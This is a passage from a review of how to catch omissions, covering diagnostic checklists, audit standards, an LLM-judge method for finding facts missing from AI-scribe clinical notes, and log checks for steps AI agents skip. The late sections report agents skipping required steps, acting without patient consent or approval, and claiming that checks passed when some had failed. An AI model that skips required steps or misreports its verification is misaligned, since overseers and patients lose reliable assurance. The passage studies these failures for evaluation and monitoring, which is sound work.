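None of these studies compared compulsory and optional answers on the same list, so the value of requiring an answer is still uncertain. The radiologists who ticked abnormalities on Williams and colleagues' list could leave any box blank, and almost all of them found the breast mass. Naming the item may be enough when the abnormality is large and the list is short. Compulsory answers are also unusual in medicine. Of the 25 different checklists that Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues (2022) reviewed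 in *Checklists to reduce diagnostic error*, only five required doctors to tick boxes.

### General prompts and specific lists

Trials of diagnostic checklists provide the most direct comparison between telling people to think of other possibilities and showing them those possibilities. A doctor who never considers the right diagnosis is in a similar position to a reviewer who never thinks of the missing fact.

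Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, had 90 medical students diagnose six simulated patients who were short of breath. They randomly assigned the students to work without help, to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered, or to do the same with a list of 17 possible diagnoses. Each student's list contained the right diagnosis for only three of the six patients, and the researchers warned the students that it might be incomplete.

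| Help given | Correct diagnoses | Time per patient | Average confidence (10 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 2 min 59 s | 59 |
| Prompt to write down and rank diagnoses | 53% | 3 min 28 s | 65 |
| Prompt and a list with the right diagnosis | 75% | 3 min 52 s | 73 |
| Prompt and a list without it | 43% | 4 min 20 s | 68 |

The prompt alone made no significant difference. A list that included the right diagnosis raised accuracy by 26 percentage points. With a list that omitted it, accuracy fell from 49% to 43%, but that drop could easily be due to chance.

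If these figures held elsewhere, even a rather incomplete list would be worth having. When the list contains the right diagnosis for a share p of patients, average accuracy with the list is 0.75p + 0.43(1 − p), or 0.43 + 0.32p. At a p of about 0.19, this equals the 49% that students achieved without help. A list that contains the right diagnosis for more than a fifth of patients would therefore improve overall accuracy, though it would not help the remaining patients and might make their diagnoses worse.

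Students were also more confident with a list that lacked the right diagnosis than with no help, even though they were no more accurate. Similarly, a doctor who checks a clinical note against a list that doesn't cover family history may overlook missing family history details and still become more confident that the note is complete.

Some of Kok and colleagues' students worried about this too. They said an item such as "rib fractures" might make a reader forget about other problems with the ribs.

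Other trials have mostly found that general prompts do little. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, gave doctors diagnosing written cases a set of questions called SLOW, including "what if the opposite is true?" and "what else could this be?" A 2020 brief on checklists from AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, reports that the questions had no effect on accuracy.

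The same brief describes two studies that compared general and specific checklists. In one, Shimizu and colleagues gave medical students either a list of possible diagnoses for the case or a general checklist with questions such as whether they had taken a complete history. Only the specific list improved accuracy on difficult cases. On easy cases, accuracy fell when students used a checklist. A student whose first answer is right has little to gain from a list of alternatives and may switch to a wrong one.

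In the second comparison, by Sibbald and colleagues, neither a specific nor a general checklist significantly improved the reading of electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Earlier studies by the same group had found that the specific checklist reduced errors. AHRQ considers specific checklists more promising than general ones but calls the evidence thin.

The design of a study seems to affect whether a checklist appears to work. Al-Khafaji and colleagues found that four of five before-and-after studies reported a significant improvement in diagnosis, but only two of six randomised trials did. One of those two was Kok and colleagues' trial with medical students. In a before-and-after study, people can do better because they have practised or because they get a second chance.

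The review also found that checklists with concrete tasks, such as calculating the heart rate, reduced errors in five of seven studies, compared with four of ten for checklists with mental steps, such as considering a bias. The categories overlap, and the second also includes lists of possible diagnoses, so this comparison can't reliably show whether specific items work better than general ones.

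Across all these tools, the average benefit is small. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) combined 29 studies of checklists and other aids to clinical reasoning. After excluding three studies that trained people with the tool first, it found an average gain of 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29). That would move a typical doctor from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The analysis found no factor that led to larger gains, so it doesn't confirm that specific lists work better.

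A checklist can also make people report less. In *An Investigation of Diagnostic Accuracy and Confidence Associated with Diagnostic Checklists*, therapists who used checklists to diagnose mental disorders made fewer false-positive diagnoses but more often gave no diagnosis when the patient had a disorder. The researchers don't know why. A list of criteria that must all be met may lead people to require more evidence before reporting a problem, whereas a list of things that might be wrong may lead them to require less. A reviewer looking for omissions presumably needs the second kind.

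### Experience and the chance to look again

Checklists may help beginners but get in the way of experts. Kok and colleagues suggest that students benefit because they don't yet have a mental checklist of their own, while an imposed one disrupts a radiologist's usual routine. This explanation remains untested because the trials above did not give the same checklist to beginners and experts reading the same images.

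The radiotherapy results also fit it badly. The experienced physicists gained 20 percentage points with their checklist and the trainees about 17. The physicists' entire net gain seems to have come from noticing two kinds of error more often. With the checklist, six of the eight noticed a wrongly scaled dose, up from two, and all eight noticed poor coverage of the target, up from four. Among trainees, nobody without a checklist noticed the poor coverage, and only one of the six with a checklist did. Nealon and colleagues put this down to the difficulty of recognising the target area without much clinical experience. Trainees could use the checklist to find the right part of the plan, but they still had to judge what they saw there.

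Having a routine for catching the specific errors may matter more than general experience, though none of the trials tested this. Radiologists have read thousands of chest X-rays and have their own way of searching them. The physicists had reviewed many treatment plans, but the final checklist focused on errors typical of an automated system still under development. A doctor who has written notes for 20 years may be in the physicists' position when checking an AI scribe, because the scribe can leave out things that no doctor would forget.

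Kok and colleagues cite an experiment by Sibbald and colleagues in which doctors used a checklist to verify a diagnosis of a heart or lung condition. The checklist improved their accuracy only if they could examine the diagnostic information again. Al-Khafaji and colleagues report that Sibbald's checklist for heart examinations raised accuracy from 46% to 51%. In one of Sibbald's randomised ECG trials, where the recording is easy to consult again, doctors corrected 27% of their errors with a checklist and 4% without one.

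For an AI-written note, looking again has to mean returning to the transcript or recording.

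## Listing what should be there and checking each item

A company's accounts can be wrong because they show a sale that never happened or because they leave out one that did. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for auditing companies listed in the United States. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, treats these two errors separately. *Occurrence* is the claim that recorded transactions took place, and *completeness* is the claim that the accounts include every transaction they should.

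To check that a recorded sale took place, an auditor can pick it from the accounts and look for the documents behind it. This can't reveal an unrecorded sale, because there is no entry to pick. The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, therefore tells auditors to start from a source that includes the missing items. To find unrecorded sales, they might take a sample of shipping documents and look for each shipment in the accounts. To find unrecorded purchases, they might start from payments the company made later.

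To catch omissions in a clinical note, a reviewer has to take each fact from the transcript and look for it in the note. A reviewer who instead checks each sentence of the note against the transcript will never come to an aspirin allergy that the note leaves out. Fox and colleagues built a procedure for AI judges that starts from the transcript, and it distinguished notes with omissions from complete ones better than judges they simply asked whether anything was missing.

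### The procedure on a note with a missing allergy

Suppose a patient with a sore knee mentions that aspirin gives her hives. The doctor recommends paracetamol and asks her to come back if the knee locks. The AI scribe's note covers the knee and the paracetamol but leaves out the allergy.

First, a model reads the transcript and writes an *item list*, a numbered list of the facts a note should contain, each with a supporting quotation. The model doesn't see the note, because the note might steer it towards the facts the scribe picked out. Fox and colleagues enforced this with a program that searched each prompt for passages from the note and stopped the run if it found any. In their main test, the model listed about 39 facts per note.

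A second model then checks the list against the transcript. It removes duplicates, facts the transcript doesn't support and facts a note wouldn't normally record. In the test, this left about 38 facts. The model also grades each one as critical, supporting or peripheral.

Next, a model receives the note and the list, and marks each fact as fully recorded, partly recorded or absent from the note. It doesn't see the severity grades, because the grades might affect how thoroughly it checks each fact. If it marks a fact as absent, another model searches the note again and can overturn that answer only by quoting the passage that contains the fact. A program then confirms that the quoted passage is in the note.

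| Fact from the transcript | Severity | In the note? |
|---|---|---|
| Comes out in hives after taking aspirin | Critical | Absent |
| Should return if the knee locks | Critical | Full |
| Pain began two weeks ago, after gardening | Supporting | Partial |
| Prefers morning appointments | Peripheral | Absent |

Finally, the critical-item rule flags the note if any of these answers shows that a critical fact is absent. The missing allergy is enough to flag this note, and the missing preference for mornings doesn't affect the decision. The flag lists the missing fact, its severity and the quotation from the transcript, so a doctor can confirm the problem by looking for aspirin in the note.

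A similar case came up in the test, where one note left out an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin. The procedure identified the missing allergy, but the best of the eight judge designs described earlier did not flag the note in any of its three runs.

### How many omissions it caught

Fox and colleagues first compared the methods on 131 pairs of notes from the 47 consultations reserved for testing. A simpler version of the procedure, without the audit and severity grades, averaged a paired discrimination of 0.786 on omissions over three runs. The best of the eight designs averaged about 0.60 on the same pairs, with runs between 0.531 and 0.649. The full version scored slightly lower than the simpler one, at 0.762, but only it produces the severity grades that the critical-item rule needs.

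Fox and colleagues then applied the full version of their rule to single notes from the whole benchmark. It flagged 72 of the 293 notes with omissions (24.6%) and 3 of the 112 clean notes (2.7%). They had devised the rule after seeing results from the 47 reserved consultations, so notes from those consultations were not a fair test. But the rule did at least as well on the other 162 notes with omissions, flagging 27.8% of them.

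A single prompt caught even more. It came from the earlier GEPA search and tells the model to list the transcript's facts and check each one. The search's starting prompts didn't include this step. The model that rewrote them added it, so Fox and colleagues consider this a second, independent route to the same method. The prompt worked well only with the high reasoning budget described earlier.

| | Best of the eight designs | Full procedure with the critical-item rule | Single listing prompt, with reasoning |
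|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with omissions flagged | 8.3% | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 6.5% | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Paired discrimination, omissions | 0.634 | 0.795 | 0.670 |
| Paired discrimination, commission errors | 0.939 | 0.661 | 0.978 |
| Cost per note | $0.036 | $0.45 | $0.046 per run |

The single prompt costs about a tenth as much per run as the full procedure, but the 36.9% comes from a majority vote over three runs, which would cost about $0.14. Individual runs flagged 38.6% to 41.0% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% to 9.8% of the clean ones. The full procedure needs only one list per consultation, so it costs less per note when several notes describe the same consultation. With about four notes per consultation, it cost $0.14 per note.

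The audit and severity grading account for 71% of the full procedure's cost. Fox and colleagues suggest grading the facts while listing them, which would remove most of that cost, but they haven't tested this.

In the earlier example, 18 notes in 100 contain an omission. At the benchmark's rates, the full procedure would flag about 4 of those 18, along with 2 of the 82 complete notes. The single prompt would flag about 7 of the 18 and 5 of the 82. A clinic could follow up every flag from either method, but 11 to 14 notes with omissions would still go unflagged.

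The two methods also differ in what they give the reviewer. Fox and colleagues describe the single prompt's flag as only a score below 10, so a doctor who sees it knows to reread the note but not what to look for. The model is also asked to list what is missing, but the researchers give no figures for the accuracy of those lists.

The full procedure is poor at detecting wrong statements. An invented examination finding doesn't remove anything from the item list, so the note can still pass every closed check. A clinic using this procedure would need another judge to check the note's statements against the transcript. The single prompt also did well on commission errors, probably because it has the model compare the two documents in both directions.

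Running both methods might be worthwhile, since they caught somewhat different omissions. The single prompt flagged at least one flawed note from 77 of the 112 consultations, and the full procedure did so for another 7. Together they would have flagged at most 10 of the 112 clean notes, or 8.9%.

How much the procedure improves on an ordinary judge depends on the model. When a Gemini-family model did the closed checks on the reserved consultations, with the same lists and grades, the rule caught 22.1% of omissions, compared with 20.6% for the original model. Both flagged one clean note in 47. But the Gemini model caught 16.5% at the same false-alarm rate when it scored the whole note, so the procedure added only 5.6 percentage points.

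### Separating the list from the closed checks

The procedure gives the judge a list of facts and makes it check each one. To separate the effects of these two changes, Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the audited list but still asked for a single score from 0 to 10. Paired discrimination was 0.570 without the list, 0.634 with it, and 0.786 with the closed checks. The list therefore accounts for 0.064 of the 0.216 gain, or about 30%, and the closed checks account for the rest.

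This is a rough estimate. The 0.634 comes from one run, and the same judge's score without the list varied by almost 0.1 between runs. The lists also differed slightly, because the version that scored 0.786 used facts that no model had audited.

Asking for a single score seems to lose much of the list's benefit. Even with the list in its prompt, the judge used only four different scores across all 198 notes, and many flawed notes therefore tied with clean ones. Giving the judge a high reasoning budget raised its paired discrimination to 0.699, which was still below that of the closed checks, and cost about three times as much as they did.

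Results from other judges in the study suggest that closed checks need a fairly complete list. One judge wrote a checklist of about 25 items for each consultation and answered every item, but it scored only 0.647 on the full set of omission pairs, barely above the best of the eight designs (0.634). A cruder method that listed about 62 facts scored 0.817 on almost the same pairs. The judges differed in other ways too, but the obvious explanation is that a closed check can't reveal a missing allergy if the allergy isn't on the list.

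More facts don't seem to help beyond a certain point. On the reserved consultations, the method with 62 facts scored 0.801, within the range of scores from the runs that used about 39.

Splitting the question into general criteria didn't help either. A judge that scored each note on several named qualities reached only 0.568. A judge asked separately "how complete is this note?" must still identify what is missing.

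### Why a coverage score hides the missing fact

The cruder method normally flags a note if any fact on its list isn't fully covered. With 62 facts, it flagged 98.7% of the clean notes. The usual alternative, which fails for a different reason, is to average the answers into a coverage score and flag any note below some cut-off.

Suppose a list has 38 facts that count equally. A note that leaves out only the aspirin allergy records 37 of them and scores 97.4%. Another note records the allergy but leaves out two trivial facts, so it scores 94.7%. Any cut-off that flags the first note will also flag the second, although the second is safer.

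If all 38 facts counted equally, one missing fact would lower a note's score by 2.6 percentage points. In the test, notes without a planted omission averaged 95.3%, so they were already short by the equivalent of almost two facts. Notes with a planted omission averaged 92.9%. The actual score gave critical facts more weight and partly recorded facts half credit, but the two groups were still only 2.4 points apart.

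The critical-item rule avoids the problem by not averaging. On the reserved consultations, it caught 20.6% of the omissions and flagged one of the 47 clean notes. Using the same answers from the model, a cut-off on the coverage score that flagged the same share of clean notes caught 7.6% of the omissions.

The rule works only when limited to critical facts. When Fox and colleagues extended it to supporting facts, it caught 59.0% of omissions but also flagged 35.7% of clean notes, because good notes often leave out supporting facts.

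### Omissions that still get through

The rule was meant to catch only critical omissions, and nearly half of the planted omissions were not critical. It flagged 12 of the 142 notes with a non-critical omission. Of the 151 notes with a critical omission, it flagged only 60 (39.7%), while the single prompt flagged 89 (58.9%).

The procedure can miss an omission at any step. The first model may not list the fact, the second may grade it too low, or the third may accept a vague phrase in its place, such as "drug reactions discussed" for the aspirin allergy. The single prompt caught 53% of omissions when the note contained no trace of the fact, but only 28% when a fragment remained.

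Both methods missed nearly all omissions of facts that the note still stated elsewhere, such as an aspirin allergy removed from the allergy list but still mentioned in the treatment plan. Of 57 such omissions, the rule caught none and the single prompt caught four. In 55 of the 61 such pairs in the whole collection, the remaining statement was under a different heading from the one removed.

The judge may be right to pass such a note. A doctor who reads all of it will learn about the allergy, and by the definition in Fox and colleagues' census, a fact recorded anywhere in the note isn't an omission. Under the instructions for the simpler version's closed checks, the model should also accept a fact in an unexpected section, so it misses these cases partly because it is following instructions.

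But someone who looks only at the allergy list could still prescribe aspirin. A closed check can specify both the fact and where it should appear, such as "Does the allergy list include aspirin?" Fox and colleagues propose scoring each section separately for this reason, but they haven't tried it.

### What happened on real notes

The benchmark's false-alarm rates did not hold for notes from commercial scribes. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on the same notes they had used to test the ordinary judge, 87 with verified omissions and 174 without verified errors. They used the same rules as on the benchmark.

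| | Notes with omissions flagged | Notes without verified errors flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Full procedure with the critical-item rule | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single listing prompt, one run | 85.1% | 44.2% |

The clean notes in the benchmark were unusually complete because Fox and colleagues corrected them to match a list of facts. Real notes leave more out. The full procedure marked an average of 2.0 facts as absent from each real note, compared with 1.1 in the reserved benchmark notes. Some of the apparent false alarms may therefore be real omissions that the census missed or excluded, so the true false-alarm rates could be lower than the table shows.

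The single prompt's rule relied on sound notes scoring a perfect 10. More than 90% of the benchmark's clean notes did, but only 55.8% of the real notes without verified errors did. The share of notes that the prompt flagged also ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribe products, so a clinic would have to set the cut-off using notes from its own scribe.

With a stricter cut-off, below 8, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with omissions and 5.2% of the others. The best ordinary judge had flagged 29.9% and 9.8%, so the prompt's remaining advantage is mostly fewer false alarms. Fox and colleagues chose the new cut-off using the same notes they tested it on, so the result would probably be somewhat worse on new notes. They didn't adjust the full procedure for real notes, so nobody knows how well it would do on them at a low false-alarm rate.

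The full procedure's flags usually pointed to the right problem. It flagged 45 of the 87 notes with verified omissions, and in 34 of those 45, at least one fact it named matched an omission verified in the census. A program identified matches by comparing the words in the two descriptions, so the true share could be somewhat higher or lower.

Bedi and colleagues' system flags possible omissions in medical summaries based on how important each source sentence is and how well the summary covers it. It uses labelled examples to set the thresholds for flagging. The statistical method, conformal risk control, keeps the average rate of a chosen type of error below a chosen limit. This guarantee depends on new documents resembling the labelled ones, so a hospital that changed its scribe would probably need new examples.

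### Whether the test favours the method

Fox and colleagues built their benchmark by listing the facts in each transcript and removing one from the note. Their procedure also lists the facts in the transcript, then looks for one missing from the note, so it may do well because it repeats the steps that created the test. The same model wrote both sets of lists, and the model that audits the procedure's lists also helped verify the benchmark's omissions.

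Their best reply is that the cruder method with 62 facts did equally well on the same pairs. It used different prompts, and a different model extracted the facts, so the result doesn't depend on one model recognising its own list. They also point out that their extraction method had recovered almost every fact on lists people had written beforehand.

The researchers also had a physician judge ten notes on which the full procedure and the best of the eight designs disagreed. The physician didn't know which method had given which verdict, or whether the note had been edited, and agreed with the procedure all ten times. In six cases, the procedure had identified the fact that the researchers removed, and the other design had not flagged the note. But the physician was the study's lead author, who had designed the procedure, and ten selected disagreements can't show how often the procedure is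 right overall.

These replies deal fairly well with the concern about shared models and prompts, but they don't settle whether a note that omits a fact on the transcript's list is a documentation failure. The benchmark defines it as one, which favors any method that works from such a list. The matches on real notes help a little, because the scribes made those omissions themselves, but the same research team ran the census. Clinicians with no link to the study would have to label omissions in real notes to answer this properly.

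### Who decides what belongs on the list

The critical-item rule depends on how reliable the severity grades are. Without written criteria, even two versions of the same AI model gave the same grade to only 66% of 171 items, when about 59% would have matched by chance given how often each version used each grade. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the graders achieved, from 0 for no better than chance to 1 for perfect agreement. Here it was (0.66 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59), or about 0.18 with unrounded figures.

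Fox and colleagues then wrote a rubric, a set of definitions with examples and a four-step procedure for choosing a grade:

1. Would a competent doctor who read the note plausibly do something different because of this error? If so, it is critical.
2. Does the error remove a safety net or create a hidden risk, even if today's care stays the same? If so, it is critical.
3. Does it seriously weaken the note as a record? If so, it is supporting.
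4. If none of these applies, it is peripheral.

The rubric explicitly names a missing drug allergy as critical. A grader who is torn between two grades should choose the lower one.

With the rubric, two models from different developers reached a kappa of 0.66 on 683 items. The two comparisons used different models and different items, so the rubric may not explain the whole difference. On a harder test closer to the original one, kappa was between 0.50 and 0.56, which still suggests a large improvement.

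But agreement doesn't make the grades right. The rubric also made the models harsher: one developer's model graded 64% of a set of items as critical with the rubric and 51% without it. Without seeing the model's grades, the lead author graded ten facts that had triggered the critical-item rule and thought only one was critical. After reading the model's reasons, he accepted six as critical and considered all ten at least supporting. An outside clinician used the rubric to grade 12 findings from the census, matching the models' grades on nine and differing by one grade on the other three.

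These disagreements affect how many notes the rule flags. In the reserved consultations, it flagged only one clean note, which omitted the patient's age, 74. The physician agreed that the age was missing but graded it as supporting. A clinic that shared his view would count this flag as a false alarm, while one that treated elderly patients differently might want it.

A reviewer may not have time to look for every item in a long record. The PCAOB has auditors examine each item they consider too risky to leave to sampling, then sample from the rest. A reviewer could similarly check every critical fact and only some of the supporting ones.

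The most basic limit of a checklist is that reviewers won't check for a fact that isn't on it. Chen and colleagues, who had found that models judge single items better than they write whole lists, also tested whether larger models do better. On a task with a known complete answer, scores for judging rose from 0.60 to 0.77 between the smallest and largest models in one family, while scores for listing rose from 0.26 to 0.48, so the gap didn't close. Generating more candidates and then verifying them didn't fix the lists either.

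A transcript makes listing easier because the model can draw items from what people said instead of generating them from scratch. People writing such lists also leave things out. Fox and colleagues compared the model's lists with human-written ones for 30 consultations and found 13 important facts missing from the human-written lists. Most were symptoms that the patient had denied or advice about when to seek help.

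The PCAOB's standard on evidence requires auditors who rely on information produced by the company to test whether it is accurate and complete, or to test the controls meant to ensure that. Someone who relies on an item list could check its completeness by having a second person or model write one independently and comparing the two. This would reveal items that only one of them missed, but not items missing from both lists.

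Even a perfect list of the transcript's facts can't include something nobody said. If the doctor never asked about allergies, the transcript may not mention them, and the note will still pass every check. To find that gap, a reviewer needs a standard list of topics that every consultation should cover, such as allergies, current medicines and when to come back. A standard list will miss details specific to one patient, such as her sister's bad reaction to an anaesthetic, so a thorough reviewer would need both lists.

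## Finding the steps an AI agent never took

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to move its customer records to a new database in five steps: read the migration guide, back up the old data, migrate it, test the new database and notify the staff. The *agent log*, the machine record of what the agent did, shows that it read the guide, migrated the data and notified the staff. The new database seems to work, but the company has no backup and doesn't know whether every record arrived intact.

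A reviewer can find an allergy missing from a clinical note by checking the note against the transcript. An AI agent's log records only what the agent did, so a reviewer looking for a skipped backup has to learn from the instructions that one was required. Unlike a finished note, the log may also be incomplete when the reviewer reads it. If it shows no backup halfway through a migration, the agent may just not have made one yet.

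### When "not yet" becomes "not done"

Computer scientists distinguish two kinds of requirement for a running program, which Alpern and Schneider defined formally in 1985. A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, such as the agent deleting a customer's record. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, such as the agent notifying the staff.

If an agent breaks a rule against deleting records, the log shows the violation at a definite point, and nothing the agent does later can change that. An unfinished log can never show that the agent broke a rule requiring a notification, because the notification might still come after the last entry. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) presents a language for writing rules about agent logs. Its program checks many rules before each action, but it therefore waits until the run has ended to check any rule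 that something must eventually happen.

A deadline lets a program check the obligation sooner. "Notify the staff within an hour of the migration" is a safety property, because the bad event is now an hour passing without a notification. If the migration finished at 14:00, a program can search the log at 15:00 and determine whether the agent met the deadline.

Requiring steps in a set order has a similar effect. A program can enforce the rule "never migrate without a backup" when the agent tries to migrate, while there is still time to make one. If the rule were only "make a backup at some point," nobody could tell whether the agent had broken it until the task was over.

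Elkoussy and Perez tested this kind of enforcement on seven models and twelve types of procedure. In one version, the program blocked an action that broke a rule and warned the agent, but let the action through if the agent repeated it. Five of the seven models followed the procedures better with these warnings. A stricter version ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule. Four of the models did worse under this version than with either the warnings or no enforcement, because an agent can't complete a missing step once its run is over.

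### Abnormal test results that nobody followed up

Hospitals already search their records for actions that never happened. They use programs called *electronic triggers*, which find events that call for action, such as an abnormal test result, and flag cases where no action was recorded by a set date. For example, a trigger might flag patients who have had no colonoscopy within 60 days of a stool test that showed blood, even if no doctor suspected a problem.

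*Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a systematic review, describes a trial of such a program, which Murphy and colleagues published in 2015. The program identified patients at risk of delayed diagnostic evaluation for several cancers. The intervention shortened the time to evaluation, and more patients received follow-up care. The trial was cluster-randomised, meaning that the researchers randomised groups of patients instead of individuals. This suits a trial of alerts because a doctor who receives alerts about some patients may become more careful with the others.

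In a second randomised trial in the review, researchers alerted clinicians by email, then by telephone, and finally informed the clinical directors. Patients received more timely follow-up and diagnosis, but the intervention was less effective because some clinicians didn't respond to the alerts.

Triggers also need a date, which medical obligations don't always have. *CASNET2* (Fleming, Nicholson and colleagues, 2020), the protocol for a trial of software that tracks patients with possible cancer, describes good practice as following patients until their symptoms are explained or have resolved. A program can't check whether that obligation has been met until somebody sets a date for the next review.

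Setting the deadline is much like setting a decision threshold. With a longer deadline, the trigger flags fewer patients who already have an appointment next week, but it finds real delays later. A person still has to check each flag, because the patient may have had the colonoscopy at another hospital.

### Aligning a log with the required steps

A trigger usually checks a single obligation, whereas *conformance checking* compares the whole record of a process, called an event log, with a model of how the process should go. The method comes from *process mining*, the study of business processes through their logs. As *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) explains, the model can be a set of rules from a regulation or guideline. Conformance checking identifies each deviation from the model and calculates a *fitness* score, which measures how closely the log conforms.

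The state-of-the-art technique, according to *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026), is to build an *alignment*. A program places the log beside a sequence of steps that the model allows and matches as many steps as it can. For the migration, the result looks like this:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required | read | back up | migrate | test | notify |
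| Log | read | – | migrate | – | notify |

A *model-only move* is a step in the required sequence (the model) that is missing from the log, which means the agent skipped it. A *log-only move* is a step in the log that the model doesn't include at that point. Under the definitions in *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (2025), each kind of move has a penalty, and the program looks for the alignment with the lowest total.

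If every unmatched step costs 1, the best alignment here costs 2. The worst possible alignment matches nothing, so all three logged steps and all five required steps count as unmatched, at a cost of 8. The usual fitness score compares the two:

fitness = 1 − 2 / (3 + 5) = 0.75

The list of missing steps is more useful than the fitness score, because a migration with no backup and no test still gets 0.75, which sounds respectable. A log that lacks only the backup would get 1 − 1/9, or 0.89, and so would a log that lacks only the notification. If the agent made the backup after the migration, the program would count one model-only move where the backup belonged and one log-only move where it happened. The score would then be 1 − 2/10, or 0.80, although the backup may have come too late to help.

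The score is more informative when important steps carry more weight. Elkoussy and Perez give each rule a weight and subtract the broken rules' share of the total weight from 1. If the backup has a weight of 5, the test 2 and the other three steps 1 each, the migration scores 1 − 7/10, or 0.30. They acknowledge that the weights strongly affect the score and that their method doesn't specify how to set them. A company could avoid this problem by failing any run that lacks a critical step, much as the critical-item rule does for clinical notes.

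### When more than one route is acceptable

A fixed list of steps would produce false alarms if the agent could reasonably notify the staff before testing the database. A process model can allow several orders or routes, and the program then compares the log with the closest one.

This gives the agent the benefit of the doubt, sometimes wrongly. Suppose the guide lets an agent skip the backup and the test when the old database is empty, as long as it confirms this first. The short route is then read, confirm, migrate and notify. The log in the example is two steps short of the full route but only one step short of this one. The program would report a missing confirmation instead of a missing backup, and the fitness would rise to 1 − 1/(3 + 4), or 0.86, even if the database held thousands of records. To prevent this, the model must include each route's conditions, and the log must contain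 enough information to check them.

The alternative is to write separate rules, such as "a backup must come before the migration", which apply whatever order the other steps take. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) produced such rules automatically from written manuals, including one on airline cabin safety. A language model invented a task and wrote checks for it, such as requiring the agent to use one tool, avoid another, or use one before another. It also wrote a separate formal model of what the relevant part of the manual allows. A logic solver then searched for sequences of actions on which the checks and the formal model gave different results, and a language model proposed repairs.

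Of 703 tasks generated this way, 285 passed the automatic checks and a final inspection by the researchers, who found no task in which the language model had made the same mistake in both the checks and the formal model. Still, the 418 rejected tasks show how hard it can be to turn a manual into a reliable list of required steps. A mistake in the list would produce false alarms or missed omissions in every log checked against it.

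### How often agents skip required steps

Anand and colleagues ran six models on the 285 tasks, five times each, and recorded 10,895 failed checks. In 76% of them, the agent had left out a required action, or one that should have come before or after another step. Weaker models in particular tended to change records before looking anything up.

The 76% overstates how often agents skipped a step entirely. A required action counted as missing unless the agent took it with the right details, so ordering the wrong monitor could count as failing to order the right one. The share also depends on how many checks required an action and how many forbade one, as in *Harness-IF*, the test of coding agents described earlier.

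Skipped steps often don't affect the outcome, so they are easy to overlook. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tested agents that act on behalf of patients. The agents reached all the required outcomes in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one procedural rule in 254 of those 921 (28%). In 164 of the 254, the agent lacked a permission it needed. Across all runs, 82% of the permission failures concerned the patient's consent. The share of successful runs that broke a rule rose from 11% on the easiest cases to 45% on the hardest.

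An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did worse on a different test. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 of its runs that had received a perfect score for the outcome and found at least one procedural violation in 48 of them. In 11 instances, the agent had done arithmetic itself instead of using the required calculator. One of these sums was $248 + $259 = $507, which is correct, so skipping the step did no harm that time. Failing to ask for a patient's consent is a more serious omission.

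Coding agents skip checks on their own work too. In *AgentLens* (2026), at least 15 of 32 reviews of coding sessions reported that the agent had skipped or merged steps, started work before approval or failed to stop at a required checkpoint. One agent jumped from step 2 to step 8. At least 10 reviews found problems with verification, including claims that all checks had passed when some had failed or the necessary tools were missing.

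The developers of these systems report similar behaviour. Anthropic published five examples of Claude Opus 4.8 falling short of human researchers and labelled two of them "Cheap verification skipped". *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the company's account of 886 internal sessions with a later model, also describes an agent that skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort. The examples were chosen to illustrate failures, so they don't show how often agents skip checks.

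### Instructions lost in long lists

An agent may also drop an instruction because it has too many to follow. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on writing a business report that had to include between 10 and 500 specified words. When given 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. As the lists grew, most models increasingly left words out instead of using a wrong form, such as "accountable" for "accountability". At 500 words, Llama 4 Scout omitted about 35 words for every one it altered.

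Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports that current models included all 500 words in a 2026 rerun of this test. With longer lists, DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at about 750, while GPT 5.5 included 99% of the words up to 5,000, apart from one dip. Arize sells tools for monitoring AI systems, so it might benefit from reporting failures, but this result favours the models.

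The coding agents in *Harness-IF* often failed to carry out a step at the right moment, which is much harder than including a word in a report.

Even rare lapses add up when an agent has many rules to follow. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, reviews an experiment by Eliav in which five models received between 10 and 160 rules. With 80 rules, almost no answer from any model followed all of them, though the models may still have followed most. If a model follows each rule with probability p, and its failures are independent, it follows all n rules with probability pⁿ. A model that follows each rule 95% of the time would therefore follow all of 12 rules 54% of the time, and all of 80 rules 1.7% of the time.

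*AGENTIF* (2025), a test built from instructions for real agent applications, averages 11.9 constraints per instruction. If an agent met each constraint 95% of the time, it would violate at least one in nearly half of such tasks.

Models seem to miss some kinds of instruction more often than others. Kutomanov describes experiments by Mittal in which models had to follow formatting requirements while solving another problem. Compliance with requirements due at the end of the answer fell the most, by up to 50%, while compliance with prohibitions hardly fell. Because a model can obey a prohibition by doing nothing but must still act on an obligation when it comes due, an agent may be more likely to skip the final test than to delete something it was told to keep.

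In Mittal's experiments, repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90–100%. The equivalent for an agent might be a reminder when each step is due, but the experiments tested written answers, not long tasks.

Kutomanov also cites a reason for concern about using AI judges to check whether instructions were followed. When Harada and colleagues gave models ten instructions at once, a judge model rated 65.7% of the answers as fully compliant. A program that checked each instruction found that only 21.3% were.

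### Code that should have gone, and code that should have stayed

Sometimes the step an agent misses is a deletion. For example, an agent asked to replace an old login procedure might leave the old code in place, which can confuse whoever maintains the program later. Ordinary tests may not reveal the leftover code, because they usually check only what the program does.

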